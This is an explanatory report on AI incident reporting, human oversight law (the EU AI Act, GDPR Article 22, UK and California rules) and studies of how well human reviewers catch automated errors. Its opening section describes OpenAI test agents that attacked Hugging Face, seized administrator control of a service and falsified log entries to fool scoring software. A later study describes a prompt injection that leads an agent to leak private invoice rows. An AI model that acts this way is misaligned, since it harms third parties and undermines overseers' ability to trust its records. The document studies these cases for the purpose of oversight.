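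Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events from the intrusion. The company used the log to reconstruct the timeline and identify which credentials the intruder had touched. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model they used.

The two companies found the source of the attack by comparing records. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to one of their own test runs. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and had also found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. The match came a week after the attack ended,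 and it depended on OpenAI choosing to contact Hugging Face, which an operator with something to hide would not have done.

Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the software that scored their tests worked.

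The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. They used these to put the main events in order and follow assignments from one agent to another. In nine of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, the agent had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. The investigators could also read agents' reasons for joining an attack that the agents recognised as outside their task. To check how complete the records were, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had records of slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

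The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the team estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing some activity, and some seemed to end early. The investigators could not explain why many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified entries to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. It found no case of an agent successfully deleting or rewriting a log afterwards, but could not rule this out. The tamper-proof logs in the Stop Rogue AI Act would help against later editing, but they would also preserve entries that were false when written. Catching a false entry requires a separate record that the agent cannot influence, such as a log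 of network traffic.

Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. These agents made errors, including missing a large amount of data in one early analysis, and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. The investigators' agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that these agents had misled it.

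METR's investigation covered the agents but not how OpenAI's staff responded, so outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own technical report for that. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a test in which agents were already using the software store to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store. The responders took the store offline and made some repairs, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

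This is roughly the reverse of the crumple-zone problem. The record of what the agents did is enormous, but OpenAI describes the human decisions in a few sentences and identifies the people by role. To judge whether the advice of 27 June was reasonable, an outsider would need to know what the alert showed, who saw it, and what they knew about the agents' earlier behaviour.

### How quickly a company must report

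Outsiders cannot ask for records of an incident they do not know about. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It need not include logs or name the person in charge.

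These reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report.

Few events qualify as critical safety incidents. Theft of a model's parameters and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The only other qualifying event is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it.

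The attack on Hugging Face caused no known physical injury, so probably only the deception category could apply. The agents falsified records to fool the scoring software. But OpenAI could argue that this did not show a higher risk of catastrophe, and the state could reply that a test of hacking ability is not designed to provoke deception.

In November 2026, an expert panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the 15 days to 48 hours and expanding incident reporting, according to CalMatters. Neither change is law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting".

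The dates of the attack suggest that a shorter deadline would achieve little by itself. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced it on 21 July, which would have met either a 48-hour or a 15-day deadline. The shorter deadline would have made a difference if the law had also covered earlier warnings. For what responders found on 27 June, a 48-hour rule would have required a report by 29 June, well before the attack, while a 15-day rule would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 12 July, when the attack was already under way. For the discovery of 5 July, the deadlines would have been 7 July and 20 July.

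An early report would have helped only if someone at the Office of Emergency Services had understood it and acted. A 48-hour rule covering every suspicious test would also produce many false alarms, written before anyone knew what had happened. California already lets developers amend a report as they learn more, so they need not wait for fear of early mistakes. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. This would keep minor incidents on record without sending each one to the state, but for now it depends on the companies' cooperation.

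## Letting a person overturn an automated decision

Records may show that an automated decision was wrong, but someone still has to change it. A company or legislature that wants a person to be able to do so must decide who reviews the case, when they review it, what information they see, and whether they can change the result on their own.

### The design choices

Suppose a lender's software decides 10,000 loan applications a month and refuses 2,000 of them, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every decision would take about 1,670 hours a month, or roughly eleven full-time employees. Reviewing only the refusals would take about 330 hours. Reviewing only the refusals that applicants appeal would take about 17 hours if 5% of them appealed.

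Cheaper forms of human review miss more mistakes. Applicants can appeal only if they know there is a decision to appeal, suspect a mistake and have time to argue, and they don't appeal when they are wrongly given a loan. The lender could instead select cases for review, such as large loans or scores near the cut-off. Reviewing scores near the cut-off covers the least certain decisions, but misses those that are wrong even though the score is far from the cut-off, for example because the applicant's file contains someone else's debts. Reviewing a random sample would catch a few of these mistakes and show how common they are.

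The timing of a review also matters, because an applicant may lose the house if a mistaken refusal isn't reviewed for two months. A person who reviews the refusal before the lender sends it can correct the mistake before it harms the applicant.

Choosing a reviewer involves a compromise. A full-time reviewer knows how the software tends to behave but probably has a target for cases per hour. A worker's line manager knows the circumstances but may be the person who wanted the worker dismissed. An appeal should at least go to someone who did not make the original decision.

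A lender's reviewer who sees only a score can confirm only that it is below the cut-off. Even with the full file, a reviewer who sees the software's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. The lender could ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the answer, though this takes longer.

Finally, reviewers may have the power to change a result in theory but not in practice. If agreeing takes one click while disagreeing takes a written justification and a superior's signature, most reviewers will agree. It is reasonable to ask for a justification, since human overrides can be arbitrary, as Massachusetts alleged in the Earnest case. But a lender that wants honest reviews should ask for the same justification when reviewers agree as when they disagree.

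### Article 14, capability by capability

The EU AI Act settles some of these choices for high-risk systems and leaves most to developers and deployers. High-risk systems include software that evaluates workers or helps decide whether to dismiss them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The developer can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

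The overseer must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". They are easier to follow with an example, so take software that scores warehouse workers and recommends whom to dismiss:

1. **Understand the system.** The overseer must know what it can and cannot do, and be able to spot faults. Here, they would need to know that the software counts items scanned per hour and cannot distinguish a slow worker from a broken scanner.
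2. **Stay alert to automation bias.** The overseer must be able to "remain aware" of it. This is the weakest of the five, because someone can know about a bias and still have it.
3. **Interpret the output.** A score of 30 could mean that a worker is slower than 70% of colleagues, or that she has a 30% chance of meeting next month's target. Those call for different responses.
4. **Override.** The overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing is the hardest to build. If the software has already cancelled a worker's shifts and building pass, someone needs a way to restore both.
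5. **Stop.** The overseer must be able to intervene or halt the system in a safe state, through a "stop" button or something similar. An employer can stop a scoring program and go back to judging workers by hand, but a system that controls a machine may be dangerous if it simply switches off.

Article 14 lists what the overseer must be able to do but does not require them to do it, so a company could comply without overriding any recommendations. It also does not require a person to look at every recommendation, and it gives the worker no right to ask for a review.

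Article 26(2) also requires the deployer, here the warehouse company, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from a German engineering association, notes that deployers must also suspend use when risks or malfunctions arise. "Authority" should rule out a clerk who needs a director's permission to reject a recommendation. The duty does not mention time, but a reviewer with 15 seconds per case could plausibly argue that the company has not given her the necessary support.

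### Two people for a face match

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face matching. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who simply follows the first adds no protection. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). If the second follows the first, the figure stays at 20%. Something close to this happened in Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting in January 2020 after software matched a security-camera image with his old driving-licence photo. A contractor for the shop had also picked him out of six photos, but she had not witnessed the theft and had only watched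 the same security video.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. As a result, the rule could cover shops and stadiums more reliably than the police, even though a false match in the exempted areas can lead to arrest or deportation.

### The draft standard and the Spanish guideline

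Article 14 does not specify how to test for automation bias or how fast an overseer must be able to react. European technical standards are supposed to fill these gaps. Following them is voluntary, but once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft, and its number has changed. Earlier guides refer to it as prEN 18229-1, which was originally going to cover logging, transparency and oversight. The May 2026 version of prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, covers only logging. Oversight is now in prEN 18229-3, which the German standards body published as a draft in August 2026 and opened for comment until 7 October. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg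 government website, lists it as under development.

The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is more concrete than the Act. It divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It lists separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and sections on the time overseers have to react, overloaded overseers, and cases where no human could intervene quickly enough. Developers would have to address both awareness of automation bias and testing for it. For face matching, the draft covers reviewers' independence and technical measures to prevent the use of unreviewed matches.

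CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up their AI standards by allowing publication without a formal vote if the comment period goes well. They will then deal with the comments in the next version. The first edition might therefore still contain a serious weakness that a critic found in the oversight draft this autumn.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own non-binding guideline while companies wait. AESIA (2025) distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it takes effect, and a human "on the loop", who can reverse it afterwards. It usually recommends advance approval for high-risk systems, because the harm from a wrong decision may be hard to undo. In one of its examples, software proposes how much aid to give a poor family, and an official must approve the amount before the family receives a decision. AESIA also acknowledges that people often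 cannot approve every action when volumes are high, which is when companies most want to automate.

The guideline makes two other useful suggestions. The system should record both what it proposed and what the human finally did, so that an auditor could calculate how often reviewers disagree with it. Developers should also provide a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong answers, such as an unsuitable dose of insulin, to test whether the overseer notices. AESIA would restrict this mode to test environments because a planted error in real use might cause harm. This is sensible, but people who know they are being tested tend to pay more attention. Airport security avoids this problem by inserting images of fake weapons during real X-ray screening and telling the screener immediately afterwards.

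### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 14 of the AI Act is addressed to companies. An individual's right to challenge an automated decision comes mainly from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Act leaves in place. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a general prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects.

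There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also include suitable safeguards.

A rule about "solely" automated decisions seems easy to avoid, because a company could pay someone to approve them without reviewing them. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines adopted in 2018. They want oversight to be meaningful rather than a token gesture, with a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

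Courts can disagree about whether a particular review is good enough. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021. In 2023, the appeal court decided that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

A bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, gave the applicant a low score. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted the information used in the score, and argued that the bank had made the decision. But the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the applicant could not get a useful explanation from either.

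In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Credit bureaus can therefore fall under Article 22 even though they never refuse anyone a loan. The ruling helps with the supply-chain problem because it puts duties on the company that understands the calculation. How heavily the lender must rely on the score is less clear. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time, so a lender that often departs from the score could argue that its case is different.

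### The right to an explanation

To contest a decision, a person needs to know how it was made. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a mathematical formula is not.

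Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful" explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including credit scoring and employment. It applies only if the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law does not already provide it.

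Article 86 omits the word "solely". It covers decisions that the deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it still applies when a human made a real choice. But it gives the person only an explanation and not a second decision. It will probably have little effect on employment decisions until December 2027, when the postponed rules for such high-risk uses begin to apply.

The EU may still change Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning it from a right with exceptions into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an automated decision could also be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make the contract exception much easier to use. These changes are part of a proposal on data law that appears to be still under negotiation, so the existing Article 22 continues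 to apply. They are not in the separate law that the EU adopted in July 2026, which, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery.

### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026, generally lets companies make significant decisions by software alone. They no longer have to show that automation is necessary for a contract or that the person consented. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

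In exchange, companies must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards are close to those in the GDPR, but the starting point has changed, because an employer in the EU must first find an exception that allows the automated decision.

The UK Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. This puts into statute what the European authorities had put into guidelines. But the Act does not define meaningful involvement, and a minister can issue regulations on which kinds of review count. A future government could therefore make the safeguards much broader or narrower without a new Act.

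### California's test for a human reviewer

The California privacy agency's rules require businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions in employment, housing, education, financial services or healthcare to comply by 1 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making.

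The agency narrowed the range of systems covered as it rewrote its drafts. In 2023, it proposed to cover any system that facilitated a human decision "in whole or in part". The next version covered systems that substantially facilitated a human decision, meaning that the output was a "key factor", according to the National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*. After wide criticism, the agency settled on a much narrower definition, under which a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement" (quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2025).

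For human involvement to count, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse it, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This test is demanding, and one of the clearest in any of these laws. But a company that passes it no longer counts as using automated decision-making technology under the rules, so it need not give people the advance notice or the chance to opt out that the rules otherwise require. The law firm Manatt observes in *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* that this brings California closer to the GDPR's focus on fully automated decisions.

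A business that automates the decision can also avoid having to offer an opt-out by letting people appeal to a qualified human. It can therefore choose between properly reviewing every decision and reviewing only those that people appeal. Given the numbers in the loan example, most large businesses will probably prefer appeals.

### SB 947 and the bill before it

California also has a new law on firing and discipline, Senate Bill 947. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

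If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human cannot do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on such a system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom to contact for more information. The employee can request a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used.

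The law does not define "primarily". Some cases will be difficult, such as a mass layoff in which software ranks the staff and an executive approves the list. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026), current and former Meta employees have sued the company over a similar process, alleging that it used several internal AI systems to score, rank and select people for dismissal. An employer could argue that the executive made the decision, and employees could challenge that by asking how many names the executive changed.

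Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system, SB 947 shifts the burden of proof to the employer, which must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. The clause seems to contain a drafting mistake, because it refers to using a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and omits dismissal, but mentions dismissal later in the same sentence. A court would probably read it as including dismissal, though an employer's lawyer could argue otherwise.

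The law is the second attempt by Senator Jerry McNerney. Newsom vetoed his first bill, SB 7, in October 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". The text of the California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025) included several protections that are missing from the new law:

- written notice to workers at least 30 days before the employer began using a system, and an up-to-date list of all the systems in use;
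- notice to job applicants;
- coverage of independent contractors, and of "deactivation", which is how gig companies dismiss them;
- a ban on using customer ratings as the only or main input for employment decisions;
- a copy of the worker's own data from the last 12 months, where SB 947 requires only a description.

Newsom's objection explains why the notice requirements disappeared, but not all the other cuts. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the new bill at first kept deactivation and the 12-month copy, and would have let workers sue for damages. Legislators removed these before passing it, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, had also announced a ban on systems that use workers' personal information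 to predict their behaviour. The final law bans only predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and punishing them for it.

The duty to review is stronger in SB 947 than in SB 7 in one way and weaker in another. SB 7 required the reviewer to look at the output and gather any other relevant information, but did not specify what should happen if the two disagreed. SB 947 does specify this, but it lets the human corroborate the decision using the data behind the output "or" other information. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers, says that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. That would be good practice, but under the statute the supporting information only "may include" these.

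### One dismissal under five rules

Suppose Ana works in a warehouse that scores its workers with software from an outside vendor. Her score falls for three weeks because her scanner keeps losing its connection. Her supervisor records the fault in a maintenance log, which the software does not read. The software recommends dismissing her, and the company does.

Whether she can do anything about it depends on where she works and on what the manager did between the recommendation and the dismissal. The table assumes that all the rules are already in effect, that the software counts as high-risk under the AI Act, and that it uses no sensitive data.

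| Rule | Nobody reviews it | Manager approves in seconds | Manager checks only the scan data | Manager checks other evidence and can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Prohibited without an exception | Probably the same | Open to dispute | Does not apply |
| UK Act | Allowed, but Ana can contest it | Probably the same | Open to dispute | Safeguards do not apply |
| California privacy rules | Apply | Apply | Probably apply | Do not apply |
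| SB 947 | Prohibited | Prohibited if the score was the main basis | Probably allowed | Prohibited if the manager finds the score misleading but still uses it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Ana can get an explanation | Ana can get an explanation | Ana can get an explanation | Ana can get an explanation if the score contributed |

If a manager approves Ana's dismissal in a few seconds, the word "solely" has different effects in Europe and California. Under the GDPR, Ana can argue that an empty review does not count, as the Uber drivers did. She can also cite SCHUFA to argue that the vendor made an automated decision, because her employer drew strongly on its score. Under SB 947, the manager's approval might be enough to show that the company did not rely "solely" on software. Ana's case would then depend on whether the company relied "primarily" on it, and the company would lose if it could not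 show that anyone had corroborated the score.

The case is harder if the manager checks only the scan data. Ana did scan fewer items, so the manager honestly confirms the score. Under SB 947, this is probably sufficient corroboration, even though the manager has repeated the software's mistake. California's privacy rules are stricter because they require the reviewer to analyse any other relevant information, which includes the maintenance log. The European guidelines would favour Ana for the same reason. In the UK, a tribunal or regulator would have to decide whether a sincere review that could not have found the problem was "meaningful".

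The word "substantially" makes the most difference when the manager is careful. Suppose the manager reads the log and talks to the supervisor, but wrongly concludes that the scanner was working most of the time. California's abandoned draft of the privacy rules would still have covered the dismissal if the score was a key factor, but the final version does not, because a qualified human was involved.

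Under both the GDPR and the UK Act, Ana loses her right to have a human reconsider the decision afterwards if someone properly reviewed it beforehand, even though careful reviewers make mistakes too. She might still have a claim under ordinary employment law, and the AI Act lets EU countries protect workers more strongly than it does. Colorado's new law instead offers human reconsideration when technology "materially" influenced a decision, but only to the extent commercially reasonable.

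Even a successful challenge might not get Ana her job back. Article 22 and the UK Act entitle her to have a person hear her objection, but they don't guarantee a different decision. Most employment in California is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason. If the manager finds the maintenance log and rejects the score, SB 947 forbids the company to use the score against her, but the company can still dismiss her for another lawful reason or none. It would then have to convince the Labor Commissioner that the score was not the real reason.

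## Testing whether human review works

Ana's chances depended largely on whether a manager had properly reviewed the software's recommendation. The rules are based on the assumption that a proper review finds mistakes. Researchers have tested it on recruiters, doctors, programmers and people supervising AI agents.

A reviewer can accept a wrong decision or overturn a sound one, so review helps only if it corrects more decisions than it spoils. Automation bias leads reviewers to accept wrong decisions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that look for security flaws in software, summarises earlier research that divides the bias into two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, as when a lender confirms a machine's mistaken refusal of a loan. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, as when the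 lender approves a loan that the machine should have refused.

### Approving an agent's next step

Many AI agents ask the user for permission before taking a risky action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a request can mislead the user. In its example, a user tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. One supplier's note contains malicious instructions that lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user cannot tell from the request that the file contains the raw rows they wanted to keep private.

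The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
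| The same facts, with a sentence stating their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information seems to have helped, but people still approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests on the best screen. The benefit of adding the summary sentence is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is that the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the data are also compatible with a small increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on either screen.

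Real reviewers may do worse, because unsafe requests are rarer in ordinary use and people often miss rare things. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people supervise an AI agent better when they have fewer approval requests to review. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. For a second group, an AI model approved eight routine actions and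 left the other ten for the person to judge, including all seven that overreached. This group had fewer requests to review but blocked only 53.9% of the seven.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. It did worst, blocking 97 of 245 overreaching actions, or about 40%. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

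Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Almost everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and a real user might be glad it did. When that action is excluded, people who judged every action blocked about 68% of the overreach. The simulation also took only about 11 minutes and put nobody's own money or data at risk.

Over months of use, fatigue probably matters more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, because they could otherwise face hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.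 An agent that learns from past approvals could therefore wrongly infer that a tired user wants everything they approved.

Supervision sometimes helps. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Hossain and colleagues had each participant complete eight tasks alone and eight while supervising an agent, on interfaces designed to manipulate users. They report that supervising an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

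### Checking finished work

People who use a coding agent often see only the finished program. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

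Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not have revealed the problem.

They went beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those they only did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and they recognised the defect in 30 of these and fixed it in 26. The other two fixes came from reading and editing the code directly.

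Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. People who find a defect then have to spend time fixing it, so the difference doesn't prove that giving reviewers more time would help.

Feedback may help more. After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks were relevant. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Any extra alertness may also wear off quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

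### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer must be able to judge a case without the software, and may lose that ability by relying on it. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published an observational study of colonoscopies, in which doctors examine the bowel for precancerous growths. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795), according to The Hospitalist. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648) and in 25.3% of those they did with it.

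HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But something other than AI may have caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier.

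If the loss of skill is real, it undermines the usual plan for when an AI system fails, which is to have an experienced person take over. The loss would also be hard to notice while the software is working. An employer could check for it by having reviewers regularly decide some cases without the software.

### Recruiters, lenders and biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest of these experiments, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers under time pressure and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then used the results to train software that predicted who would perform well.

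In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Some chose without help. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

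The warning made no difference to how often people followed the advice. With either AI, they chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the gap between the two grades was fairly wide. The discriminatory advice still influenced their choices. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

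Gaudeul and colleagues call the behaviour algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, because most participants would have earned more by always following it. So the professionals ignored much of the useful advice and also absorbed some of the bias. They overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences about applicants.

The experiment does not show what a well-trained overseer could do. The researchers paid participants based on how well their chosen applicant performed, did not penalize discrimination, and gave no guidance on when to override. But real employers may not do much better. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance.

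*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians visual explanations of the advice did not correct this.

### Comparing the pair with either one alone

*AI Consilium* reports that reviews published in 2026 found that clinicians with AI help did better on average than clinicians alone at several diagnostic tasks, though results varied widely. This is encouraging for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, but it is little evidence about whether a rule requiring human review works. Testing such a rule requires comparing the AI with a reviewer to the AI alone.

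*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and compared each human-AI pair with the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average the pairs did worse by about 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call a small effect. MIT Sloan notes that combinations tend to work better where people outperform the AI on their own, and in tasks that involve creating content. Where the AI was better, people often made the result worse by overruling it at the wrong times.

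These experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most involved much weaker AI than companies use now. If software keeps improving and reviewers do not, human review will more often reduce accuracy. That would weaken the claim that a human makes the decision safer, but there would still be other reasons for review. For example, someone who loses a job may still be owed a hearing.

Research also suggests that a tool's effect changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, in which Kentucky judges adjusted their decisions to a new risk score and then gradually returned to their old habits. A test in the first month may therefore be a poor guide to how people will use a tool in its second year.

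### Cigna's batches

Unlike the participants in these experiments, who looked at the cases, Cigna's doctors reportedly rejected claims without opening patients' files. According to a March 2023 report by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, they denied more than 300,000 payment claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged tests that did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

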